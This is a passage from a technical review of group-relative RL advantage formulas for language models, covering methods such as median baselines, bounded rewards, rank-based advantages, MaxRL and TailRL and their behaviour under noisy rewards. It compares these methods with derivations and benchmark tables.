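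When rewards are binary and the group size is odd, the more common reward is the median. Rollouts with that reward get an advantage of zero, so the whole update comes from the less common outcome. The median distance is also zero, so each reward's difference from the median is divided by ε alone. Kim does not give the value of ε, but if it were 0.0001, a lone success with a reward of 2 would get an advantage of 20,000. Adam and gradient-norm clipping would limit the resulting step, but the KL penalty would have little effect compared with the reward. These large advantages cannot fully explain the gains from using the median, because the Dr. GRPO version skips the division and still gained 4.4 points on average with two rollouts.

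The median also changes the weights of the prompts. Take groups of three without the division, let p be the chance of success, and let d be the average gradient of successes minus that of failures. The log-probability gradient averages zero over all rollouts, so successes average (1−p)d and failures −pd. A group has one success with probability 3p(1−p)² and two with probability 3p²(1−p), so the expected total is

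$$3p(1-p)^2\cdot(1-p)d + 3p^2(1-p)\cdot p\,d = 3p(1-p)\,\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]\,d$$

The mean baseline gives 2p(1−p)d. The median baseline gives 0.75 times as much at p = 0.5, and approaches 1.5 times as much when p is near 0 or 1. So relative to prompts of medium difficulty, the median gives the hardest and easiest prompts up to twice as much weight as the mean does. On binary rewards, MC-GRPO therefore increases the weight of rare successes. A run with a mean baseline and the same prompt weights as MC-GRPO would show how much of the gain comes from this change in weighting.

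No reward in Kim's experiments is extreme, and the formula would give an extreme reward a very large advantage. For rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 50, the median is 0.5 and the median distance from it is 0.2. The last rollout therefore gets an advantage of about 248, whereas under GRPO no advantage in a group of seven rollouts can exceed 2.45.

### Bounding each reward

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that a robust centre cannot solve this problem alone. If the divisor ignores the outlier, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the differences among the other rollouts vanish. Their method, RoVR-GSPO, therefore bends each reward's distance u from a robust centre before dividing:

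$$\chi(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+u^2}}$$

Small distances pass almost unchanged, and none can exceed 1. The divisor is the root mean square of the bent values.

The formula was tested on 5,000 saved groups of 16 by shifting one reward in each group and measuring how much of the advantage differences among the other fifteen survived. When the shift was about 28 times the typical spread within a group, 15% survived under standard normalisation and 53% with bounding. When the shift was four times larger, 3.6% survived under standard normalisation and 52% with bounding. A robust centre without bounding preserved 3.5%, no better than the ordinary mean.

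The second part of RoVR-GSPO acts on token probabilities. GSPO computes one importance ratio per rollout from the average log-ratio of its tokens. RoVR-GSPO uses a robust average instead, so a few extreme log-ratios have less influence. When Li and colleagues disturbed a fifth of the tokens in saved rollouts, the robust average moved 87% less than the ordinary one. The benefit for clipping was smaller because GSPO's clipping range was so narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004, that an upward disturbance of this size still changed the clipping decision for about 48% of rollouts with either average.

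In training experiments, RoVR-GSPO had a higher mean score than GSPO in all 20 combinations of model, reward and mathematics benchmark, with three runs each and matched budgets. The table breaks down the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a learned reward model, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Parts in use | Gain over GSPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Bounded rewards only | 1.00 |
| Robust token average only | 2.20 |
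| Both | 3.97 |

Used alone, bounding the rewards gives about a quarter of the full gain. About 2.8 of the 3.97 points come from AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems.

The same model still gained 2.08 points with a rule-based verifier, although such rewards have no extremes to bound. For binary rewards and the simplest version of the robust centre, the bounded formula gives the same advantages as GRPO. The bounded deviations then take only two values and sum to zero, as GRPO's deviations do, so dividing by their root mean square gives the same result. The version in the experiments first splits the rewards into blocks, which can shift the centre a little. Most of the gain with the rule-based verifier therefore probably comes from the token average or from variation between runs.

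### Ranks and caps

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, go further and discard the size of the rewards. They work on summaries and chat, where a learned reward model supplies the score. Such models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, so their ordering should be more reliable than their scale. The answer in place $k$ out of $G$ gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(k-1)}{G-1}$$

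For eight answers, the advantages run from +2 to −2 in steps of 0.57. In the earlier group, which had rewards from 0.2 to 0.8 and a single reward of 50, the answer with 0.8 would get +1.43 instead of −0.36. This protects modestly against a wrong extreme score, because the answer with 50 still ranks first and its advantage falls only from 2.65 to 2.

Ranking discards the size of the differences between rewards. If three answers score 0.500, 0.501 and 50, their ranks are evenly spaced. Like GRPO's standardisation, ranking also gives random scoring errors full weight in a group of equally good answers. It is poorly suited to binary rewards because it has to break ties arbitrarily.

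GPT-5 compared answers from GOPO and GRPO models trained for the same number of steps. At the end of training, GOPO won 50% to 58% of comparisons across three sizes of Qwen3 and two tasks, averaging 54%. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps.

Smaller steps cannot explain these gains, because ranking raises the mean squared advantage from 1 under GRPO to 4(G+1)/(3(G−1)), or 1.71 for groups of eight. By the calculation of Choi and colleagues, this makes the random part of each update about 31% longer. Adam would cancel much of a uniform increase, but the KL penalty would still be weaker relative to the reward, and they report that GOPO moves away from the reference model faster. For the two larger models, they ended training when GOPO reached a fixed KL divergence and compared it with GRPO at the same step, so GOPO may simply have progressed further in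 training by then. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence, or giving GRPO a higher learning rate, would test this.

*LongR* keeps the size of the reward and caps only its negative extreme. It rewards a model for quoting passages that the question and document make easier to predict. If L(s) is the average negative log-probability of a quoted passage on its own, and L(s | x, c) the same quantity given the question and document, the reward is

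$$r = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}$$

A passage that is easy to predict on its own makes L(s), the denominator of the reward, small. With L(s) at 0.1 and L(s | x, c) at 1, the reward is −9, far larger in magnitude than the 2 points for a correct answer. Preventing this reward from falling below −1 raised the LongBench v2 score from 36.23 to 36.98. That gain is within the noise of the evaluation, because the score of the model trained without the limit ranged from 35.79 to 37.77 when only the random seed for generating answers changed.

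*LongR* also tested discarding the reward's magnitude by replacing it with 1 when it exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This lowered the score from 36.23 to 34.10 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 35.44 to 33.95 for the 4-billion-parameter one. An unbounded version, which rewarded the raw difference L(s) − L(s | x, c), scored lower still, at 32.41 and 31.61. It gave higher rewards to obscure passages, so it differs from the other versions in what it rewards as well as in its range.

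### Lucky guesses and the weight of a prompt

Wang and colleagues object to large advantages for rare successes because some of those successes are lucky guesses, which are more likely on the 56% of their training problems with small answer sets. Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every success the same advantage. With $n_+$ successes and $n_-$ failures in a group,

$$A_+ = 1, \qquad A_- = -\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

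GRPO's advantages for the same group are $\sqrt{n_-/n_+}$ and $-\sqrt{n_+/n_-}$. Multiplying both by $\sqrt{n_+/n_-}$ gives the SignBalance values. Because every rollout in the group shares this factor, a lucky guess keeps the same weight relative to the rest of its group, and a sound solution on an equally hard prompt loses as much weight as the guess does. So in any group with both outcomes, SignBalance changes only how much the prompt counts. In Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier on the prompt's update changes from $\sqrt{n_+n_-}/G$ to $n_+/G$.

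| Successes out of 16 | GRPO, success / failure | GRPO, prompt multiplier | SignBalance, success / failure | SignBalance, prompt multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | 0.24 | +1 / −0.07 | 0.06 |
| 8 | +1 / −1 | 0.50 | +1 / −1 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | 0.24 | +1 / −15 | 0.94 |

The method reduces extreme advantages of one sign but increases those of the other. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of sixteen correct answers, that answer gets an advantage of −15 instead of −3.87.

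On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, SignBalance averaged 36.61 over eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.24 for GRPO and 36.27 for DAPO, which does not correct for guessing. Nearly all the gain over GRPO came from the four benchmarks that Wang and colleagues class as having small answer sets, where the average rose from 38.5 to 43.1. On the other four, the average rose from 30.0 to 30.1, and MATH-500 fell from 56.6 to 53.6. On Qwen2.5-3B, the overall average rose from 42.80 to 43.78.

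The evidence for the 0.5-billion-parameter model is limited. The differences on SAT-Math and AMC are about four questions each. Wang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same average they report, and they report no repeated runs. But they show that SignBalance stayed ahead through most of training, so the gap doesn't depend on one lucky checkpoint.

It's also unclear whether the benchmark gains have to do with guessing. Almost all the training problems require free-form answers, so the model had little chance to earn rewards by guessing a letter. In both examples that Wang and colleagues give, the GRPO model works out the right answer and then picks the wrong letter, which may be a problem with the answer format.

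Their estimate of how often guessing works is also too high. Always answering "2" solves 2.69% of the training problems. They report that choosing at random among the ten most common answers solves 20.6%, but a random choice cannot succeed more often than always giving the most common answer. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is among the ten, so a random choice would solve about 2%. Lone successes are also most likely on hard problems, and small answer sets are less common on the hardest problems (46%) than on the easiest (69%).

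The result of one of their ablations doesn't match its formula, which standardises the rewards of successes and failures separately. When rewards are binary, all successes have one reward and all failures have another, so every rollout gets an advantage of zero and training should not have changed the model. But its MATH-500 score rose from 48.4 to 55.8, so the code must have done something different from the formula.

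Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent, which averaged 37.80 on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.00 for a similar agent, Search-R1. One benchmark accounted for about 70% of that difference, and the gain on three others was below 0.1 points.

### Learned reward models and noisy supervision

A learned reward model can rank two answers wrongly without giving either an extreme score. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discount rollouts whose advantage would change sign if the reward model were slightly different. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features h. The smallest change to those weights that flips the sign of rollout j's advantage has length

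$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. A rollout with $\Delta_j$ below ε therefore gets the opposite sign. The program sets ε from each batch so that a chosen share of rollouts falls below it, 40% in one set of runs.

True quality was measured with a stronger model that had labelled the reward model's training data but took no part in training the policy. The table shows how often the stronger model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, with three runs per setting.

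| Model and task | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 42.3% | 50.8% |

Ono and colleagues test the smaller-steps explanation more directly than the other studies. They compared SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO at several KL coefficients, using Pythia 1B on summaries. SignCert-PO did better at 0.005 and 0.01, and both methods collapsed at 0.001. Dr. GRPO's peak quality was below SignCert-PO's final quality, so stopping it at its best point would not have closed the gap. The gain therefore does not come only from staying closer to the starting model. Assigning the same discounts to random rollouts would be a useful further check on whether the gain depends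 on the fragile signs.

*VRPO* (2025), a variant of PPO, tries to remove noise through the value model, which PPO trains to predict expected reward. It adds a training loss based on a frozen language model's uncertainty and limits how much information can pass through the value model. *VRPO* reports better results than PPO and GRPO with noisy rewards. Random errors can average out in a value model's predictions because it learns from many prompts, whereas GRPO's group mean uses only a handful of rewards. Systematic errors would not average out, because the value model would learn to predict them.

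Neither method targets extreme rewards. SignCert-PO in effect subtracts $\varepsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$ from the size of each advantage, so for a given feature distance, a larger advantage loses a smaller share of its weight. An answer with a greatly inflated score would count as reliable. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address errors of magnitude.

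## Experiments that increase the weight of rare successes

Limiting extreme rewards also limits what a model learns from its rarest good answers. Several research groups argue for giving these answers more weight instead. They say that training on average reward concentrates a model on the good answers it already finds often, while the rare ones become rarer until they no longer appear in training and can't be reinforced. This shows up as a rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@k at high k, sometimes to below the model's level before RL.

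### How a group misses a rare solution

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update overlooks a rare solution. Suppose a model solves a prompt with probability μ, and one rare kind of correct solution makes up a share τ of its rollouts. A group of N rollouts contains no such solution with probability $(1-\tau)^N$. Some of those groups are entirely correct or entirely wrong and produce no update. Subtracting them gives the chance of an update that misses the rare solution:

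$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

With μ at 0.5 and τ at 0.01, the probability that a group produces an update but misses the rare solution is 49% for groups of two, 92% for eight, 72% for 32 and 8% for 256. Very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution, so the probability peaks in between, close to the common group size of eight.

A solution that isn't sampled tends to lose probability, because probabilities must sum to 1 and an update that makes the sampled answers more likely takes probability from the others. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a model with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers. The mode equations of Rad and colleagues predict a similar concentration even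 with infinitely large groups, so finite group size is not the only cause.

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, where k is the number of successes, G is the group size and γ is usually 0.5. In a group of 16, this barely changes the weight of a group with one success and cuts the weight of a group with 15 successes by three quarters. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

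| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

F-GRPO scored 6.2 points higher on pass@256 than GRPO with the same group size, but this only returned the model to its level before training. Much of that gain may come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match F-GRPO's smaller average advantage, they recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points. They recovered only 0.5 of the 1.3 points that F-GRPO gained on pass@1, so the reweighting probably has some effect beyond making updates smaller. Across three models and three algorithms (GRPO and its variants DAPO and CISPO), the method raised pass@256 in all nine comparisons, by 3.9 points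 on average, and never lowered pass@1.

A maze experiment complicates the explanation. The checker accepted only one path per maze, so the model had no alternative solutions to lose. F-GRPO with γ at 0.5 still raised pass@256, from 67.3–76.9% across group sizes to 75.9–96.5%. GRPO must have stopped solving some mazes altogether, and F-GRPO probably helped by spending less of each update on mazes the model already solves.

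### Correct but improbable proofs

A success can also be rare because its text is improbable, even when other rollouts in the group succeed with more probable text. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied this case in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step, so a wrong proof never earns a reward. They trained a theorem-proving model on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. Training with GRPO raised pass@k for k up to about 16, but at high k the trained model scored below the untrained one.

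To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the original model and checked which had become more likely after training. The most probable proofs usually became more likely and the least probable almost never did, a pattern they call rank bias. GRPO's formula gives every correct proof in a group the same advantage, so they suspect the optimiser causes the bias.

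Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward of a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable one. A wrong proof still gets zero. If a theorem is easy enough that at least 28 of the 32 attempts succeed, and the correct proofs are spread evenly over the probability ranks, the most probable correct proof gets less than the group's mean reward, so training makes it less likely. This may explain the method's small loss on pass@1 and pass@2.

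During one pass over the theorems, a model without updates solved 7,707 of them, GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the unlikeliness reward solved 8,023. Making two updates per batch instead of one worked nearly as well, solving 8,008. He and colleagues explain that the first update pushes the probable proofs past the clipping limit, so the second acts on the improbable ones. All the improved runs also used a stronger KL penalty, which on its own prevented the decline at high k but brought little further improvement.

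Two other teams tested the unlikeliness reward outside theorem proving. In the F-GRPO comparison on mathematics, the reward raised GRPO's pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.1 and left pass@1 about the same. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a bonus for rollouts whose internal representations differ from those of the rest of the group. The bonus matched the unlikeliness reward's pass@256 with a quarter to a half as many samples, but on AIME 2024 the unlikeliness reward scored slightly higher up to about 64 samples.

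Penalising wrong rollouts can also preserve diversity, without extra weight on successes. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments in which this penalty alone improved pass@k at every k, while reinforcing only correct rollouts reduced diversity.

### Maximising the logarithm of success

Ordinary training maximises p, the probability that the model solves a prompt. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximise log p instead, as supervised training does for a correct label. They call the method MaxRL. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the objective favours prompts that the model rarely solves. It also has a direct connection with repeated attempts. Since pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, its gradient is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla p$, and summing a geometric series gives

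$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

Ordinary training keeps only the first term of this sum. With N rollouts, dividing the summed log-probability gradients of the K successes by K instead of N gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms. Adding rollouts therefore changes the objective as well as reducing variance. *RL2ML* (2026) extends MaxRL to a wider family of objectives and preserves this exact match between estimator and objective.

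In practice MaxRL also subtracts the group mean, which gives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\bar r}, \qquad A_{\text{success}} = \frac{N-K}{K}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -1$$

MaxRL differs from GRPO only in dividing by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. A lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +15 instead of +3.87. With binary rewards, this again changes only the weight of the whole prompt. In Bay and Yearick's formula, MaxRL's multiplier is (N−K)/N.

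| Successes out of 16 | SignBalance | GRPO | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

MaxRL does the exact opposite of SignBalance, the remedy for lucky guesses. Both papers report gains over GRPO, but they measured different things. SignBalance's gains were in average accuracy, mostly on benchmarks with small answer sets, while MaxRL's largest gains are in pass@k.

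The clearest of those gains came from a 3-million-parameter model that learned to solve mazes by training on a million different ones. At every k that Tajwar and colleagues tested, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat RLOO (a method close to Dr. GRPO) with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

In the GSM8K experiment, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over the same problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30, so a shorter experiment would have ranked MaxRL below them. Only MaxRL stayed above the untrained model's pass@k for much of the run.

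MaxRL equalled or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to find one equally often.

### From success to every reward level

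MaxRL needs binary rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold τ as a separate test that a rollout passes if its reward exceeds τ. If p(τ) is the probability of passing, the average reward is the integral of p(τ) over all thresholds. The paper's method, TailRL, instead maximises the integral of log p(τ).

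The weight of each rollout follows from a simple rule. At every threshold, the rollouts that exceed it share one unit of credit equally, so a rollout with reward $r_i$ collects

$$\omega_i = \int_0^{r_i} \frac{d\tau}{\#\{j : r_j > \tau\}}$$

Suppose seven rollouts have a reward of 0.2 and one has a reward of 1.0. Ordinary training weights each rollout by its reward divided by eight, which gives 0.025 for each of the seven and 0.125 for the best one. Under TailRL, all eight rollouts share the credit for thresholds below 0.2, so each receives 0.2/8, or 0.025. Only the best rollout exceeds the thresholds from 0.2 to 1.0, so it receives another 0.8, for a total of 0.825, or 6.6 times its ordinary weight.

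Subtracting the group's average weight turns 0.025 and 0.825 into −0.1 and +0.7. These are eight times the weights in ordinary training, −0.0125 and +0.0875. TailRL therefore changes only the prompt's overall weight when there are two reward levels, as MaxRL does, but with three or more it also changes the relative weights of the rollouts within the group.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow C++ programs. A wrong program earned a reward of 0 and a correct one earned its speed-up over the original, so copying the input reliably earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. A typical group of 16 rewrites with one real improvement might contain 12 wrong programs, three copies of the input and one program that runs three times as fast. The table gives the advantages for this hypothetical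 group.

| Program | Reward | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | −0.48 | −0.38 | −3 |
| Copy of the input | 1 | +0.80 | +0.63 | +1 |
| Three times as fast | 3 | +3.36 | +2.63 | +33 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO give the fast program about four times the weight of each copy, so the three copies together have nearly as much weight as the fast program. TailRL gives the fast program 33 times the weight of each copy.

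In the actual runs, with three seeds per method, the models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input program. Over 98% of their programs were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1, while TailRL's reached 2.92. On new programs, the best of 1,024 attempts from TailRL ran 7.7 times as fast as the input on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO. TailRL also produced more wrong programs. Since its average reward was still higher, and RLOO is designed to maximise average reward, the baselines had got stuck at a poor solution rather than giving up rare large speedups for a better average.

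The second test used text mazes in which a rollout earned partial credit for getting closer to the goal and full credit only for a shortest path. Ramasubramanian and colleagues used starting models that found shortest paths between about 0.01% and 1% of the time. At the lowest success rates, TailRL learned reliably but GRPO and RLOO did not. PKPO, a method that maximises the best result of a fixed number of attempts, also improved but had a lower pass@1 than TailRL. With better starting models, TailRL, GRPO and RLOO performed about equally well.

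At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one in 600 groups of 16 rollouts contains a shortest path. Much of TailRL's early progress therefore probably came from rollouts that were better than the rest but not complete successes. With a binary reward, nearly all groups would have given no training signal, however the rollouts were weighted.

The third test trained vision-language models to click on the right element of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1,024 with 8 attempts for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 7-billion one. With a single attempt, TailRL beat GRPO's pass@1,024 at both sizes. TailRL needed far fewer attempts mainly because the baselines gained little from extra ones. All three methods used identical settings apart from the advantage formula, so separate tuning might have helped the baselines, as a lower learning rate did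 for GRPO in the F-GRPO comparison.

### When the rare success is a mistake

Extra weight for rare successes has helped most when the model produces good rollouts occasionally but not often, when training runs long enough, and when the user can draw many answers and check them. Gains were smaller and less consistent when the model gave only one answer. The rewards in these experiments were also accurate or close to it. Lean checks proofs exactly, the mazes have known solutions, and Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured program speed in a simulator so that timing noise could not look like an improvement. Test suites and learned reward models are often less reliable.

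If the reward of 1.0 in the group of eight is a scoring error, that rollout also gets 6.6 times its ordinary weight. If the verifier accepts one of 16 wrong answers to a prompt the model cannot solve, MaxRL's update towards the error is about four times as large as GRPO's. The problem is worse when rewards are unbounded. In the earlier group of eight with one reward of 50, Dr. GRPO gave the outlier an advantage of 43, and TailRL's rule would give it 345.

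Random errors also reduce the useful signal more under MaxRL. With error rates $e_+$ and $e_-$, the verifier rewards a share $q = e_+ + Jp$ of rollouts, and maximising log q gives the gradient $J\,\nabla p/q$. MaxRL therefore keeps a fraction $Jp/q$ of the signal it would get from an error-free verifier. The table gives the fraction each method keeps, in very large groups, on a prompt the model solves 1% of the time.

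| Verifier | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 2% of wrong answers | 98% | 57% | 33% |
| Misjudges 10% of all answers | 80% | 26% | 7% |

MaxRL still gives this prompt more weight than the other methods do, but the false positives get that weight too.

TailRL has a further problem with random errors, because its theory assumes that the same rollout always earns the same reward. Suppose seven rollouts use an approach that always scores 0.5, and the eighth uses one that an unreliable scorer rates 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both approaches average 0.5, so ordinary training favors neither. Under TailRL, the eighth rollout gets a weight of 0.5625 when it scores 1 and nothing when it scores 0, which averages 0.28. Each of the others averages 0.067. Errors that average to zero therefore push the model towards whichever approach is scored least consistently. MaxRL doesn't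 have this bias, because it treats two approaches the same if they earn a binary reward equally often.

### Tests with flipped rewards

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested HA-DW, a method that favours hard prompts, with deliberately wrong rewards. They argue for the method on the grounds that a group of responses to a hard prompt produces an update only if it contains at least one success. The mean reward of such a group therefore overstates the model's true success rate, and each success gets too small an advantage. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.875 under Dr. GRPO instead of 0.99.

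This bias exists only in groups that contain both outcomes. Averaged over all groups, Dr. GRPO's update is (G−1)/G times the true gradient for every prompt, hard or easy. HA-DW is therefore better understood as deliberately favoring hard prompts than as correcting a bias.

HA-DW keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. When a group does worse than that estimate, the method increases the advantages of successes relative to failures. For example, if the estimate is 50% and one of eight rollouts succeeds, the success gets about 1.9 times its usual advantage and each failure gets about 0.9 times. When a group does better than the estimate, the method does the reverse. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, with correct rewards and with flipped rewards on a random subset of hard prompts.

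| Method | Correct rewards | Flipped on some hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.5 | 43.5 |
| GRPO with HA-DW | 48.7 | 44.1 |

The flips lowered HA-DW's score by 4.6 points and GRPO's by 3.0, which shrank HA-DW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.6. Five repeated runs with correct rewards confirm the 2.2-point lead, but no repeated runs support the 0.6-point lead. Still, the result fits the prediction that extra weight on hard prompts makes errors there more harmful, though not harmful enough in this case to cancel the benefit.

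MaxRL uses much larger weights, but it has been tested less rigorously. In a Stanford course project, *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, Budianu and Bejar trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 50 steps to reach target numbers by arithmetic. With correct rewards, the model reached a pass@1 of 0.513 and a pass@32 of 0.780. With 10% of the rewards flipped, pass@1 fell to 0.298, but pass@32 fell only to 0.740. They ran each setting once and did not train another algorithm on the task with the same flips, so the drop does not show that MaxRL is more sensitive to reward noise than GRPO.

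Their setup may also have exaggerated the damage. To save memory, they computed advantages from all 16 rollouts but updated the model on only eight, including up to six successes. When a false positive was the only success, it therefore kept its advantage of +15, but only seven of the 15 failures, each with an advantage of −1, remained to offset it.

One experiment compared algorithms on a toy problem with 12 possible answers per prompt. When 10% of the rewards were flipped, MaxRL's pass@1 fell from 0.665 to 0.455 and RLOO's from 0.891 to 0.827. But MaxRL was already far behind RLOO with correct rewards, so the toy problem does not resemble the tasks on which MaxRL helps.

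Budianu and Bejar's most useful result comes from partly undoing MaxRL. Early in training, they reduced the weight of groups with fewer than four successes, and then relaxed the limit. With correct rewards, this made almost no difference to pass@1 (0.510 instead of 0.513). With 10% flips, it raised pass@1 from 0.298 to 0.419 and pass@32 from 0.740 to 0.760. The gain in pass@1 is far larger than the typical difference of 0.02 they report between repeated runs, but they also report that pass@1 varies more when rewards are noisy.

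## Experiments on unlikely tokens and mismatched probabilities

All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, but tokens with a very low probability under the model change the parameters a lot, while those with a probability near 1 barely change them. Researchers disagree about whether training should limit the effect of unlikely tokens, and have reported gains both from limiting it more and from limiting it less.

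### Why unlikely tokens have large gradients

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model samples token s, the derivative of $\log p_s$ is $1-p_s$ for that token's own logit and $-p_k$ for the logit of any other token k. The absolute values add up to

$$(1-p_s)+\sum_{k\neq s}p_k = 2(1-p_s)$$

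If their advantages are equal, a token with a probability of 1% has a gradient 99 times as large as one with a probability of 99%.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove that the gradient at earlier layers also lies between two multiples of $1-p_s$. The multipliers are products over many layers, so the two bounds could be very far apart in a deep network. Their measurements are more convincing than the proof. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles, the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p_s$.

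They also updated the model using only tokens with probabilities below 25%. This changed the model in nearly the same way as a full update, and it changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than an update on those tokens alone did. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with probabilities above 75% in rewarded rollouts became more likely, although a positive advantage is supposed to raise their probabilities.

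Unlikely tokens produce large gradients, but this does not prove that they have too much influence, because the model samples them less often. Suppose the model samples a common token with 99% probability and a rare one with 1%. In 100 rollouts, it samples the common token 99 times, and each sample gives a push of 0.01 towards that token. It samples the rare token once, which gives a push of 0.99 the other way. If all 100 rollouts have the same advantage, the pushes cancel exactly, as they should when the choice does not affect the reward.

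Removing the rare token's push upsets this balance. When a rollout is rewarded and its advantage is positive, only the pushes towards the common token remain, so entropy falls. Entropy rises when a rollout fails and its advantage is negative, because the remaining pushes are away from the common token.

### Opposite changes, similar gains

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p + 1 - \alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti) updates the model first on tokens with probability below 50%, then on the rest.

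On the puzzles, the two methods improved a 3-billion-parameter model by 35.9% and 38.5% over GRPO, and by 46.2% when combined. On mathematics, they raised average accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.3 points across two training sets, and combining them brought no further gain.

The first method probably doesn't work by ending the dominance of unlikely tokens. A 1% token still has 70 times the gradient of a 99% token when α is 0.3, the value used for the puzzles, and 89 times when α is 0.1, the value used for mathematics. The method is also sensitive to α, and values outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than GRPO on the puzzles. Reversing the order of Lopti's two updates, so that it trained on the likely tokens first, did worse than GRPO and eventually led to collapse, so the extra update alone does not explain Lopti's gain.

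*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives unlikely tokens more weight, by multiplying each advantage by $1+\alpha(1-p)$. The table compares both changes with DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using scores averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

| Weight on unlikely tokens | Average accuracy | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (DAPO) | 42.12 | 57.86 |
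| Reduced | 43.11 | 53.63 |
| Increased | 43.75 | 62.33 |

Both changes beat DAPO on average accuracy, by 1.0 and 1.6 points, so they differ little on this measure. The difference in pass@16 is much larger, but the two runs also had different clipping. The run with reduced weight used an upper clipping limit of 0.24, as Yang and colleagues recommend, instead of 0.28, because training was unstable at 0.28. A tighter upper limit lowers entropy, so it may explain part of the lost diversity.

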